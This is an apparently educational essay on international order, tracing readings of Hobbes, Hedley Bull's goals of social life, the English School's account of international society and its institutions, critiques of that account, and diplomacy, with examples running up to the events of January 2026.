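
### What did Hobbes mean?

Scholars also disagree about where the remark places Hobbes among theorists of international relations. On the realist reading, which starts from his comparison of sovereigns to gladiators, Hobbes thought that states struggle for power with no morality to restrain them. The National Interest reports that E. H. Carr ranked him as the second great realist, after Machiavelli, and that Morgenthau attributed to him the "extreme dictum" that the state creates morality as well as law.

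The historian Noel Malcolm, whom Grewal quotes, objects that this interpretation has become "fixed and ossified", and at worst a caricature. Malcolm accepts that, in legal terms, states are exactly like persons in the state of nature. People who form a commonwealth acquire legal duties to one another but still have none to outsiders, and their sovereign manages those outside relations. In his view, this does not mean that states must live in the same misery, or that anything they do to one another is reasonable.

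*What Hobbes Really Said* explains how sovereigns can have duties without a common law. Hobbes's laws of nature are rules for staying alive, and the main one is to seek peace. They bind each person for that person's own sake. Someone who should not eat poisonous berries has a duty about the berries, but does not owe it to them. Likewise, a king should keep the peace with his neighbour because war endangers him, even if he owes his neighbour nothing. The duty lapses when keeping it would be too dangerous, but not merely because there is no ruler. For example, Hobbes thinks one should carry out one's part of a bargain if the other side has already carried out its own.

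Hobbes's practical advice fits this account better than it fits the caricature. He approved of defensive leagues and foreign trade. Jaede adds that Hobbes compared war for profit to gambling, which leaves most players poorer, and that he thought kings who wanted glory could look for it in music or poetry. The National Interest cites a law of nature requiring people to allow trade to all alike. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, although Armitage found the law in *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes left it out of both *De Cive* and *Leviathan*.

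Grewal goes further and treats Hobbes as a theorist of international peace. On his reading, Hobbes thinks people fight mainly because they are afraid and each must judge alone what counts as a threat. A properly constructed state, which Hobbes called a well-ordered commonwealth, makes that judgment for its citizens and calms the passions that led them to fight. Calmer citizens have less reason to want foreign wars, so a world of such states would be largely peaceful. Hobbes would then not have needed a ruler above states, because good government at home would bring peace both within and between them.

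Hobbes's own words offer some support for this. The National Interest quotes him as saying that if people gave up their false opinions, mankind might never have to fight again, except over space as its numbers grew. But Grewal acknowledges that Hobbes implied the theory more often than he stated it. The theory also leaves a gap, because two well-governed states still have no common judge to say whether a new fortress is a threat. Each must decide for itself, as individuals did before they had a government. The lawyer's prediction that nations will invade whenever they see an advantage is also hard to reconcile with Grewal's reading, unless Hobbes was thinking only of badly governed nations.

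Glen Newey defends the realist reading against historians such as Malcolm. In Grewal's summary, Newey argues that states hold back from striking first because they are so obviously unequal in strength. This lets him explain Hobbes's remark without supposing that good government makes states peaceful. But the sentence in *Leviathan* mentions the industry of subjects and not inequality between kings, so inequality does not seem to be the reason Hobbes gave, though he could have given it.

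Armitage finds two ideas in Hobbes's scattered comments. One is that the law of nations is simply the law of nature applied to states. The other is that states live in a state of nature as fearful competitors. Hobbes never worked out in detail how they fit together, and later readers tended to take up one or the other. Seventeenth- and eighteenth-century lawyers, such as Samuel Pufendorf, mostly discussed the first. Hobbes became known as the theorist of international anarchy only in the twentieth century, after scholars had come to think of international relations as anarchic and wanted a famous predecessor.

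Bull's reading of Hobbes reconciles the two ideas. Under the laws of nature, states should seek peace and keep their agreements, but they have to do so only when it is safe. It is safe less often under anarchy than under a common power, so Hobbes can recommend treaties and still expect some of them to fail.

In *Domestic entanglements*, Levin and MacKay (2018) question the assumption that Hobbes's state of nature contains only separate individuals. Drawing on feminist scholarship, they point to his account of the family as a natural political community, in which children learn to live under authority before any state exists. Hobbes grants in *Leviathan* that the peoples of America had government within small families. If hierarchy can exist in the state of nature, it can presumably exist among states with no common ruler, and Levin and MacKay suggest that some international hierarchies may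 form in a similar way. A weak state that obeys a strong one in return for protection may be safer than an isolated person would be, but it has no court to turn to if its protector threatens it.

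## Order and the elementary goals of social life

Whether states can have order without a ruler depends partly on what order is. Hedley Bull defined it in a 1971 essay, *Order vs. Justice in International Society*, which *Remembering Hedley* reprints, and developed the definition in his best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977). In the essay, he notes that a row of books on a shelf has a pattern that a heap on the floor lacks. If someone has also arranged the row alphabetically, the pattern helps a reader find a particular author. When Bull writes about order in social life, he means a pattern that serves a purpose, as the alphabetical arrangement does.

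A pattern can serve one purpose and defeat another. The court of Louis XVI and the revolutionaries disagreed about what counted as order in France, and Western governments in Bull's day often used the word for whatever arrangement they preferred. Bull wanted a definition that could apply to France before and after its revolution, and to a world led by either the United States or the Soviet Union, so he tied order to purposes he thought people have in every society, whatever else they want.

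On this definition, regularity is not enough for order. If two kingdoms raid each other every spring, next year's raids are predictable, but they are still disorder. Bull accepts that order makes behaviour easier to predict, and that people value order partly for this reason. Peace does not guarantee order either. Europe was at peace at the time of the Munich agreement in 1938, but its states were hardly secure against Hitler. States may sometimes have to use force to keep order.

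### The three goals

A society need not perfectly achieve security against violence, the keeping of agreements, or stable possession. Stable possession does not require private property. A village that holds its pasture in common still needs to know that the next village will not drive off its sheep.

Bull calls these goals elementary, primary and universal. They are elementary because people with no expectation of safety, honesty or stable possession would hardly count as a society. They are primary because other goals depend on them. People cannot run a university together, for instance, if they expect to be robbed. They are universal because every known society seems to take some account of them. Bull does not infer that they must always come first, and a society may reasonably risk lives for its religion or independence.

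### Where the goals come from

In a note to *The Concept of Order in World Politics*, the first chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, Bull credits the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart as a main source for this analysis. Hart drew on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume.

Hume explained rules of property by limited generosity and limited abundance. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he observes that most people care a good deal about others, but mainly about their own families and friends. This partiality sets families against each other when there is not enough for everyone. Possessions cause most of the trouble because, unlike peace of mind, they can be stolen and are as useful to the thief as to the owner.

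In *Of Justice*, Hume tests the explanation by imagining a world where nature supplies everything anyone could want, and another where people care about strangers as much as about themselves. Nobody in either world would mark out property, just as people seldom do with air. Hume then imagines the opposite extremes, where the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, and a decent man stranded among ruffians may arm himself with anybody's sword. Rules of property are useful only between these extremes, where people usually live.

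People can adopt such rules without a ruler or even a promise. Two men rowing a boat keep time because each sees that he benefits from it as long as the other does the same. Hume thought that the rule of stable possession develops slowly in the same way, as people suffer from breaking it and come to trust each other to keep it.

Hume extended the argument to governments in *Of the laws of nations*, where he holds that princes, like their subjects, must respect possession, transfer it only by consent, and keep promises. Without the first there would be constant war, without the second no trade, and without the third no alliances. But states need one another less than persons do, so Hume thought these duties were weaker between states. He noticed that people forgive a minister who deceives a foreign court more readily than a gentleman who breaks his word. Hobbes had remarked that kings protect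 their subjects' industry, but Hume's argument implies a drawback. A state that can support its people alone can survive its neighbours' distrust, and so has less reason to earn their trust.

Hart restated the case without Hume's theory of the passions. *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), starts from the fact that most people want to go on living. He then lists five plain facts about them, each of which gives them a reason to have certain rules:

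1. People are vulnerable to attack, so they need limits on violence.
2. They are roughly equal, in that nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, so everyone has reason to accept mutual restraint.
3. Their altruism is limited. Angels would not need rules against harming others, and devils would not keep them.
4. Resources are limited and take work to produce, so people need some form of property. Because they divide the work among themselves, they also need to exchange things and make binding promises.
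5. Their understanding and strength of will are limited. Some will grab a quick gain at the expense of their own lasting interest, so there must be penalties.

Hart insists that these facts could have been different. Some animals have shells so hard that others of their kind can barely hurt them, and if people were like that, the ban on killing would lose its most obvious purpose. Bull's three goals follow fairly directly from the facts about vulnerability, altruism and resources. The fifth fact is harder to reconcile with order without government. Hart thought penalties were needed mainly to protect those who would obey willingly from those who would not, and a group may agree completely on its goals but have no one to impose penalties.

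### The goals of the society of states

Bull holds that states also pursue three goals of their own, and he ranks them by how states have behaved. The highest is to preserve the society of states itself, against a conqueror such as Napoleon or against movements that would replace states with something else. The second is the independence of each state. A government puts its own independence first, but the great powers have sometimes sacrificed another state's independence, as when Poland's neighbours partitioned it in the name of the balance of power. The third is peace, which states want as the normal condition between them, though they have repeatedly gone to war to stay independent or to stop one power from dominating the rest.

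The three general goals also appear among states in altered forms. States limit violence by, for example, protecting one another's envoys, expecting a government to give a recognised reason for going to war, and restricting how armies may fight. They uphold promises through the rule that treaties are binding (*pacta sunt servanda*). Mutual recognition of sovereignty is the counterpart of stable possession. Sovereignty resembled property more closely when kings inherited provinces much as other people inherited farms.

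### Why rules are not part of the definition

These examples are all rules, yet Bull leaves rules out of his definition of order. The university lecture notes *Class on Hedley Bull* compare order without rules to a perfectly competitive market, which produces an efficient result although no buyer or seller aims at one. Order among states might arise in a similar way. Bull names three facts that would favour it even if no state felt bound by any rule: no state is strong enough to dominate the others, all fear war, and their economies depend on one another.

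If order were defined to include rules, realists who attribute it to power and fear alone would be wrong by definition. Leaving rules out makes the disagreement one about causes, which evidence can help to settle. Bull thought that power and fear are seldom enough, because states with a common interest still need guidance on how to act on it. In 1971 he found it hard to conceive of international order without rules. He separated the two more firmly in the book, where he treats rules as a nearly universal means to order.

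### People before states

Bull distinguishes order among states from *world order*, meaning order among human beings as a whole. He holds that world order is morally prior. States form, merge and disappear, but there are always individual people, and they are the ultimate members of any human society. He therefore considers order among states valuable only as a means to order among people.

Yet most of *The Anarchical Society* is about states. Humphreys (2017), in *Bull's Political Vision*, attributes this to Bull's provisional judgement about what mattered most in the 1970s, and notes that Bull wrote mainly about "the present time" and the years up to 2000. Bull described the book as an implicit defence of the states system. By his own standard, that defence would fail if some other arrangement gave people more safety, more reliable agreements and more secure possession.

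### Tyrannies and sacrificed states

Suppose a dictator allows no elections and no free press but leaves people alone if they don't oppose him. The streets are safe, courts enforce contracts, and families keep their farms. This country has order by Bull's definition. He could accept that result, because he never claimed that order was all a society needs.

Many real tyrannies fail the test, however, because violence by the government counts too. Stalin's police shot nearly 700,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them to fill regional quotas. The killing was organised and the state was firmly in control, but its subjects had little security against violence.

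A society that keeps slaves is harder to classify. Citizens of ancient Athens had courts, contracts and property, including slaves. Bull's definition does not specify how many people must benefit before a pattern counts as order. The most sensible answer is that order comes in degrees and that Athens had much more of it for citizens than for slaves, but then anyone who calls a society orderly has to specify for whom.

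The same answer helps when states destroy a member of their system to preserve the system. By Bull's ranking, the system may still be orderly, since its preservation comes before any one member's independence. But the victim has lost its independence and its possessions, which international order is also meant to protect. Because Bull puts people before states, the judgement should depend on what happened to the inhabitants. If the partition prevented a general war and they lived much as before, order among human beings may have gained. If the new rulers drove them out or killed them, the survival of the other states is a poor excuse. The powers that divide a country also have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

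### Circular, thin or partial?

*Class on Hedley Bull* argues that Bull's reasoning is circular. If a group must advance the three goals to count as a society, then all societies advance them by definition, and calling the goals universal adds nothing. This is a fair criticism of how Bull presents the list, but he could repair the argument by identifying societies in some other way, say as groups whose members have lived and worked together for generations, and then checking whether they all restrain violence, keep promises and respect possession. Hart's argument also avoids the circularity, because it starts from the wish to survive and from facts about people and their surroundings.

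Another complaint is that the goals are too general to guide anyone. A government can't use them to work out which of two conflicting promises to keep, or who owns a disputed province. When India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, its defence minister, Krishna Menon, argued that Portugal had been committing "permanent aggression" there since 1510. Portugal could appeal to four and a half centuries of possession. Both governments could accept that states should respect what belongs to others and still disagree about who owned Goa.

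Bull would have granted this, since he was describing the minimum that people need to live together. A minimal list also suits governments that disagree about religion, democracy and the position of women, because they can agree to leave one another's territory alone without agreeing on how to live. In *Remembering Hedley*, his colleague Adam Watson recalls that Bull personally favoured liberal values but expected a world of some 200 very different states. The goals help us judge whether a set of rules provides order at all, but choosing between rival sets requires a further principle.

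The third objection is about power. Carr, for instance, held that strong states use their influence over opinion to win acceptance for rules that suit them. Bull conceded much of this, accepting that the dominant members of any society shape the form of its rules, including which kinds of violence they forbid and whose property they protect. But he held that everyone, weak or strong, has an interest in some limits on violence, some trust in agreements and some rules of possession.

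Bull's reply shows that the weak need rules, but not that the rules they get make them better off. A rule of stable possession favours whoever holds the land when others start to respect the rule, and a people who have just lost their land may reasonably want more instability before that happens. Bull listed the revolt of non-European peoples against Western dominance among the things that had weakened international society. For those peoples, the revolt was how they gained the independence that international society was supposed to protect. Humphreys reports a related criticism from Pasha, a contributor to the same volume, that Bull's account of "Third World" demands for justice does not adequately capture the legacy of empire.

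The rules can also change in favour of the weak. Bull wrote in 1971 that international law upholds treaties a victor has forced on the loser. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, voids a treaty if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force.

### Order and justice

Bull asked how well order among states could accommodate the demands for justice that people actually make, without offering a theory of justice of his own. A small state's demand for equal rights fits fairly well, because sovereignty already belongs equally to small states and large ones. Individuals' demands fit much less well. Bull writes that governments, by recognising one another's sovereignty, enter into a "conspiracy of silence" about their citizens' rights. A government that takes up the cause of another's dissidents challenges an understanding that helps to keep the peace.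 Demands on behalf of humanity as a whole fit worst, since they would put immigration and the distribution of capital under a common judgement, and governments are unlikely to give up control of either.

International action for human rights is therefore selective. The victors of the Second World War tried German and Japanese leaders, but not their own. Black South Africans were heard abroad because other African governments took up their cause, but no such group of states supported the Tibetans. The methods that keep order infringe even the rights of states. In Bull's day the Soviet Union imposed order on the smaller countries of eastern Europe, and the United States on those of the Caribbean.

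Bull described three attitudes to the conflict between order and justice. Conservatives put order first. Revolutionaries put justice first and expect a better order to follow. Liberals hope to avoid the choice, because they think that righting wrongs strengthens order. Bull agreed with the liberals where there was wide consent. Britain agreed to India's independence, and it suppressed the slave trade with the authority of the Congress of Vienna. Neither change did lasting damage to international order. Without such consent, he thought, order and justice did conflict. He criticised African governments for calling apartheid a threat to peace when they themselves were proposing to break the peace for the sake of justice, through military intervention. Apartheid ended through internal resistance, outside pressure and negotiation, without the intervention Bull had in mind, so the choice was less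 stark than he made it seem.

Bull concludes that order comes before justice in one sense, since people cannot secure their rights where there is no safety or trust, but this does not mean that order should always take priority. People value order largely because it protects human beings, so anyone defending an existing order has to consider how unjust it is. A strong order can also survive some violence in a just cause, and Bull thought the nuclear peace had made the world safe for wars of national liberation. But it is hard to judge beforehand how much violence an order can withstand. Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia in 1914 to punish it for the murder of an archduke, hoping the war would stay local, and it spread across Europe.

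## International society: rules and institutions without a government

Bull thought that most of the order among states comes from common rules. He distinguished an *international system*, in which states have enough contact that each must take the others into account, from an *international society*, whose members also consider themselves bound by common rules and share institutions. States can trade, fight and even sign treaties for centuries without forming an international society.

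The Greek cities of the fifth century BC had common gods, a common language, and customs about heralds and truces. Persia belonged to their system, since it invaded them twice and later paid for Sparta's fleet, but Bull placed it outside their society. The line between system and society is blurry even here, because both sides apparently recognised at least one rule, the one against killing envoys. Herodotus tells how the Spartans threw a Persian king's envoys down a well, and later sent two of their own men to the next king to be killed in return. He refused to kill them, saying that he would not break the law of mankind as Sparta had.

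The Ottoman Empire is a harder case. For three centuries European governments traded with the sultans, fought them and sometimes allied with them, yet neither side thought they lived under the same law. The European powers formally admitted the empire to the public law of Europe only in 1856, in the treaty that ended the Crimean War.

Bull's clearest cases are the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors. In 1246 the Great Khan Güyük answered a letter from the pope by ordering him to come in person and submit. The Mongols believed Heaven had given them the whole world, so they regarded peoples they had not yet conquered as rebels rather than neighbours. The conquistadors carried a document announcing that the pope had granted the Americas to the Spanish crown, which they read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. Both the Mongols and the Spaniards justified their actions by rules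 that their victims did not share.

Some later writers doubt that Bull's distinction is worth keeping, because it is hard to have regular contact without any rules. Friedner Parrat (2024), in *Change in international order?*, sets it aside and counts empires as orders too, provided their members deal with one another in rule-bound and fairly predictable ways. The distinction is still useful for asking whether the parties think they owe each other anything.

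### Eight jobs that a government would do

Bull listed eight things that someone must do before a rule has much effect. Inside a country the government does most of them, but Bull argued that in international society, states do them themselves.

| Job | Who does it among states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | States, by treaty or by custom | The 1982 convention on the law of the sea |
| Communicating them | Governments, by what they say and what they do | Sending a warship through a strait to show that it is open to all |
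| Administering them | National officials, and organisations that states set up | The Universal Postal Union |
| Interpreting them | Each government's own lawyers, or a court if both sides accept it | A government's legal advice before a war |
| Enforcing them | The injured state and any others willing to help | Western sanctions on Russia since 2022 |
| Legitimising them | Governments, by persuading one another that the rules deserve support | Votes in the United Nations General Assembly |
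| Adapting them | States that drop an old rule and win acceptance for a new one | Claims to the seabed after 1945 |
| Protecting them | States, by maintaining conditions in which rules can work | Preventing any one state from dominating the rest |

International society can adapt its rules without a legislature. In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals under the sea off the American coast, although no settled rule gave them to the United States. Instead of protesting, many other governments made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty recognised coastal states' right to these resources. But this way of changing rules favours powerful states, because others are more likely to copy the United States than to copy a small country.

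Interpretation and enforcement work less well. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for mining its harbours and arming rebels against its government. The United States withdrew from the case, lost it in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Locke had predicted this kind of trouble where there is a law but no impartial judge whose rulings are backed by power. States do the eight jobs well enough for postal rules and often for borders, but they do them worst when a powerful state badly wants to break a rule.

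### The Nuer and other peoples without rulers

Bull found evidence in anthropology that such arrangements can last. The Nuer are a cattle-herding people of what is now South Sudan. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who lived among them in the 1930s, found no courts and nobody with authority to give orders. If a man killed another, the dead man's kin had a right to revenge. The killer would run to a "leopard-skin chief", who despite the title was only a mediator with some ritual standing. The chief sheltered him and negotiated a payment to the victim's family, ideally forty cattle or more.

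The chief could not make the victim's family accept a settlement, but they often did because they had to share pasture with the killer's family and might marry into it. Settlement was harder between people who lived far apart. Groups that feuded with each other would join forces against a more distant group, so a strong attacker might face a large coalition.

Nuer groups resemble states fairly closely. The rules come from custom, the injured group enforces them, and other groups decide whether to help. Bull saw that the comparison also fails in several ways. The Nuer shared one religion and way of life, and a killer who avoided the rituals feared supernatural punishment as well as retaliation. States disagree about religion and much else. A sovereign state also claims exclusive authority over its people and territory, whereas a Nuer usually had relatives by marriage on the other side who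 wanted the feud to end. Finally, a feud fought with spears can do less harm than a war between states.

The Nuer mostly observed these restraints among themselves. They regularly raided their Dinka neighbours for cattle and captives, and owed no compensation for killing a Dinka. Stateless peoples therefore show that rules can work without a ruler, but they are weak evidence that rules will work between strangers.

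### Law, war and the great powers

Bull defined an *institution* as "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals" (quoted in Williams, *Mislaid foundations and lost opportunities*). An institution in this sense does not need a headquarters. Bull named five: diplomacy, which lets states communicate and bargain; the balance of power, which keeps any one state from dictating to the rest; international law; war; and the management of common affairs by the great powers. Ian Hall, writing on the website E-IR, points out that Bull's chapters on these institutions draw heavily on Martin Wight, and finds Bull's original contribution in the chapters on order.

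International law establishes sovereign states as the basic units of world politics, a role that churches or a single empire might have filled. It also sets out rules for how states coexist, and gives governments a common language for complaining about one another. Bull didn't think law was the main cause of order. States obey it partly from habit, partly because it suits them and partly for fear of retaliation. Law can also conflict with the other institutions. Keeping the balance of power might require an attack on a rising state that has broken no rule, which the United Nations Charter forbids.

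Bull (1977), in *War and International Order*, had no doubt that war had been an institution of international society and remained one, even though limiting violence is one of the goals of order. It is an institution partly because rules define it. States have largely succeeded in reserving the right to wage war for themselves and treating pirates and private armies as criminals. In his foreword to *The Anarchical Society* (2002), Andrew Hurrell quotes Bull's view that war is "unimaginable apart from rules" by which people judge how to behave in it.

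War can also serve order. According to Williams, Bull recognised three uses for it: enforcing the law, preserving the balance of power and, "more doubtfully", bringing about just change. For the third, Bull considered India's seizure of Goa, Indonesia's seizure of West Irian in 1962, and India's part in the creation of Bangladesh in 1971, all of which other states let stand. His doubts are understandable, because war gives victory to the stronger side, which need not be the side that the law or justice favours. This makes war a very unreliable method of enforcement.

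Great powers are strong states whose special position others accept. According to another E-IR essay, Bull holds that they have this position partly "by right", not only because of their armies. They contribute to order by managing their relations with one another, for example by defusing crises, and by using their greater power over smaller states. Zala's *Great power management and ambiguous order in nineteenth century international society* traces how managing order became an established role in the nineteenth century, when the great powers recognised one another as managers. The permanent seats on the Security Council are the most visible form of this role today.

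In Hobbes's state of nature, people's equality made them dangerous to one another, but Bull thought that inequality among states could help maintain order, because a few great powers can settle matters that nearly two hundred equal states would argue over indefinitely. But smaller states can do little when the great powers break the rules, and Hurrell's foreword stresses that the great powers' managerial role depends on other states seeing it as legitimate.

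### Pluralists and solidarists

Members of the English School disagree about how much a society of states should attempt. *Pluralists* want a short list of rules that let different states coexist, such as respect for sovereignty and non-intervention. *Solidarists* think states agree on enough to enforce some standards of justice together, including human rights inside other countries.

In a 1966 essay, Bull traced the disagreement to whether law should decide which causes of war are just. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, his model solidarist, held that it must. On that view, war is either a crime or a police action, and the rest of the world should help the side in the right. Pluralists reply that people may judge a cause by their own morals, but that the law should not judge it and should apply the same restraints to both armies. Bull generally sided with the pluralists.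 Williams connects this with Bull's belief that people make moral rules rather than find them in nature, so governments that disagree have no higher standard to appeal to. In his late work, Bull took more interest in human rights, though he still described them as a commitment of Western liberals that others might not share.

Pluralists also worry about how other states will interpret an intervention. Copeland (2003), a realist, raises the same concern in *A Realist critique of the English School*. Even if a state intervenes only to stop a massacre, its rivals cannot see its motives. He observes that NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 made Russia and China suspicious and gave both governments a justification for future interventions of their own. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

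Cambodia is the best case for the solidarists. The Khmer Rouge government had killed or starved well over a million people when Vietnam invaded and overthrew it in 1979. Vietnam mostly justified the invasion as self-defence. Other states condemned it, China attacked Vietnam as punishment, and the Khmer Rouge's representatives kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years. Bull himself held that order among states matters only because it serves people, and by that standard a rule of non-intervention that protects such a government is hard to defend.

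The evidence doesn't clearly favour either camp. Common enforcement seems to work when the major powers agree about the facts and trust the state that acts, which they seldom do. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and the intervention ended with the fall of the Libyan government. Russia and China complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and later vetoed much milder measures over Syria.

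### Does a pretext prove anything?

Bull argues that states' appeals to rules matter even if, as a sceptic can say, states do as they like. Following Grotius and Vattel, he distinguishes the reasons that justify a war from the motives that make it attractive. A government that wants its neighbour's coal may invent an insult or an attack as a reason to invade. Bull argues that this government still threatens order less than one that sees no need for an excuse, because by offering one it acknowledges that it owes other states an explanation in terms of rules they accept. Güyük did not acknowledge any such obligation in his letter to the pope.

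A pretext can also restrain the government that uses it. If a state claims that it is invading only to rescue its citizens, other states can ask why its troops are still there a year later. This effect is real but often small. In August 1939 SS men staged a fake Polish attack on a German radio station to provide an excuse for invading Poland, but the excuse restrained Hitler very little. He had told his commanders that nobody would ask the victor whether the story was true.

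Bull found better evidence in how states at war treat each other. Germany and the Western Allies largely kept to the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war even while bombing each other's cities, and about 4 per cent of the American and British prisoners in German and Italian hands died. On the eastern front the rules collapsed. Germany took some 5.7 million Soviet prisoners, and more than 3 million of them died of hunger, cold, disease or shooting. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, and the Nazis regarded its people as racially inferior. Two states can therefore preserve part of a society between them during a total war while one of them treats a third state as outside it. The western record may owe something to fear of retaliation, since each side held the other's men.

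Thailand and Cambodia fought over their border in July 2025. Each accused the other of shooting first and told the Security Council that it was defending itself. At least one was wrong about who shot first, but both accepted that a state may not simply take disputed land by force.

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. At the Security Council two days later the American ambassador called this a law-enforcement operation and denied that the United States was at war with Venezuela. This was a poor excuse, because a warrant from an American court gives American troops no right to enter another country, but it was still an excuse, and Maduro did appear before a judge. But President Donald Trump also said that the United States would run Venezuela and that American companies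 would go in for the oil. He told *The New York Times* that week that he did not need international law and that only his own morality could stop him, though when pressed he said his government should obey the law, depending on how one defined it. American diplomats still thought they needed a pretext, but Trump was much less sure, and if Bull is right, his attitude is more worrying than the bad legal argument.

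### Complaints about evidence

Realists and many American political scientists doubt that the English School has a theory. Copeland asks what it is trying to explain and how anyone would measure "international society". The School's historians usually measure it by the treaties states sign and the organisations they join, but these are forms of the cooperation that international society is supposed to explain. If cooperation falls, the historian can always conclude that international society had weakened, so no evidence could count against the theory. Copeland adds that the School does not explain how rules produce cooperation, or how they could reassure a government that is unsure what its neighbour will want in ten years.

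Martha Finnemore, a friendlier critic, writes in *Exporting the English School?* (2001) that she admires the School and has used its work, but finds both its methods and its claims unclear. Linklater and Suganami (2006), in *The English School on 'International Relations as an intellectual pursuit'*, quote her complaint that its authors "almost never provide systematic discussions about rules of evidence". Without such discussions, it is hard to know whether states have formed a society or only a system. A sympathetic writer on E-IR concedes this weakness and notes that the School's founders preferred participant observation to the study of causes and variables.

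The charge of circularity can be answered, and Copeland himself supplies part of the answer. He says that a proper test would use leaders' private papers to find out what they believed. Bull's pretext argument suggests what to look for. If ministers who expect no publicity still worry about whether a war is lawful, or drop a plan because they cannot justify it, the rules are influencing them. Such papers provide evidence of international society without relying on how cooperatively the state behaved. Copeland is right that English School writers have done too little of this work.

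Copeland's own example is less convincing. In September 2002, he argued that the English School could not explain why the United States was preparing to attack Iraq against the wishes of nearly all its allies, whereas realism could, because dominant powers regularly strike at threats before they grow. But that same month 33 scholars of international security, including the realists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, said in a paid newspaper advertisement that the war would harm American interests. If leading realists thought that security called for the opposite policy, power alone does not easily explain the war. The United States then spent months seeking the Security Council's approval, and when it failed to get a clear one, argued that earlier resolutions were enough. The rules influenced how the United States went about the invasion, though they did not stop it. Copeland's broader point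 still holds, because Bull's theory could not have been used to predict the decision.

### The standard of civilisation

While European states were recognising one another as equals, they were conquering much of the rest of the world. They justified this difference in treatment with a "standard of civilisation". A country qualified for full membership of international society if its government could protect foreigners' lives and property, ran courts that Europeans considered proper, and observed the laws of war and diplomacy. Lorimer, who wanted a parliament for the nations, divided humanity into civilised, barbarous and savage peoples, and thought only civilised peoples deserved full recognition.

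Peoples who failed the test lost legal authority over Europeans in their territory, as well as prestige. In Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire, Europeans accused of crimes went before their own consuls instead of local judges. Japan rewrote its legal codes and ended this arrangement in 1899, a few years after defeating China. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzō remarked in 1906 that the West had called his country barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilised once it began killing on a large scale in Manchuria.

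Edward Keene's objection, as Williams summarises it, goes beyond the charge of hypocrisy. Keene argues that Bull's history leaves out a second international society, made up of colonial powers, colonies and various half-dependent territories, which had its own idea of order. Bull's hero Grotius wrote about both societies. He had worked as a lawyer for the Dutch East India Company, and later writers used his arguments to justify colonial rule.

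Bull saw the problem. According to E-IR, he called it absurd to suppose that ancient states such as China and Persia became sovereign only when they joined European international society. This corrects the account of how membership spread, but it doesn't explain how the same governments could treat one another as equals in Europe and maintain a hierarchy abroad, each under its own rules. Keene's argument shows that a real society of equals can dominate everyone outside it, and that its members may decide who is outside partly by who is too weak to object. It doesn't show that the European rules were a sham, any more than raids on the Dinka show that Nuer customs were.

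### What would count as decay?

Friedner Parrat uses the eventual collapse of the colonial hierarchy to work out how to recognise a change in international order. She treats an institution as a practice together with the beliefs that make it seem right. An institution stops supporting order when enough states withdraw their consent, by acting against it or abandoning it. Trusteeship, the practice of ruling peoples supposedly unready to rule themselves, ended in this way. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence, and no state voted against the declaration. International order survived without trusteeship, but in a different form.

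On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the United Nations, saying they were contrary to American interests. They included the UN's climate convention and the International Law Commission, whose members drafted the main treaty on treaties. Friedner Parrat distinguishes primary institutions, such as law and diplomacy, from the secondary ones that formalise them, and most of the 66 are secondary. The climate convention lets any party leave on a year's notice, so a government that gives notice is following a rule. The United States also kept its embassies, its seat at the United Nations and its veto.

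The withdrawals matter more as a sign of what a great power is willing to do for the system than for their direct effects. Of Bull's eight jobs, they mainly affect making and administering rules, which other states can take over at some cost. Friedner Parrat's test does not specify how many states are "enough", or how much more a great power's departure should count than a small state's. Imitation by other states is worth watching. When the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, Argentina said within weeks that it would do the same.

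If a great power took territory without offering a reason, that would be stronger evidence of decay, especially if other governments stopped asking for one. They were still asking in January 2026, when France and Denmark, both allies of the United States, criticised the Venezuelan operation at the Security Council. Denmark had a particular interest in the rule because Trump would not then rule out using force to acquire Greenland.

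## Diplomacy and diplomatic immunity

Most states keep embassies in the capitals they deal with most, so that governments can ask each other to explain their actions. The staff live under the power of a foreign government, which promises not to arrest them or enter their offices. Diplomacy is probably the best evidence for Bull's view that states form a society, because governments that agree on very little else nearly always keep this promise.

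### What diplomats do for order

Hedley Bull identified five functions of diplomacy: communicating, negotiating, gathering information, reducing friction, and symbolising the existence of a society of states (Kerr, 2018, *Bull, Hedley (1932-1985)*).

Communication matters most between enemies. The United States has had no embassy in Iran since 1980, but Switzerland represents it there. In January 2020, just after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, the two governments exchanged messages through the Swiss embassy in Tehran. Negotiation is the search for terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement. Negotiators can add options beyond the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma, such as letting each side inspect the other's bases.

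Information reduces the fear that comes from guessing. An ambassador who reports that a neighbour's troop movements are a routine exercise may prevent a panic at home. Governments expect foreign diplomats to collect such information, but they also have secrets, so the distinction between a diplomat and a spy is never quite clear.

Friction between states often starts with pride. In London in 1661, the servants of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought in the street over whose coach should go first in a procession, and several men died. Ambassadors now take precedence by the date they took up their posts, which makes such disputes much less likely.

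The symbolic function of diplomacy is the hardest to test. An embassy can remind a host state that it belongs to a society of states, but perhaps only if the host already believes it does. *Is Hedley Bull’s Institution of Diplomacy Constitutive or Reflective of International Society?*, published by E-International Relations, defends Bull against a criticism by the scholar Neumann by arguing that diplomacy helps to create international society as well as reflecting it. The argument is convincing for diplomacy's communication function, since states that cannot talk to each other can hardly agree on rules.

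### What the Vienna Convention provides

Diplomats could do little of their work if the host state could arrest them whenever it disliked their government. The main rules protecting them are in the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), which nearly every state has joined.

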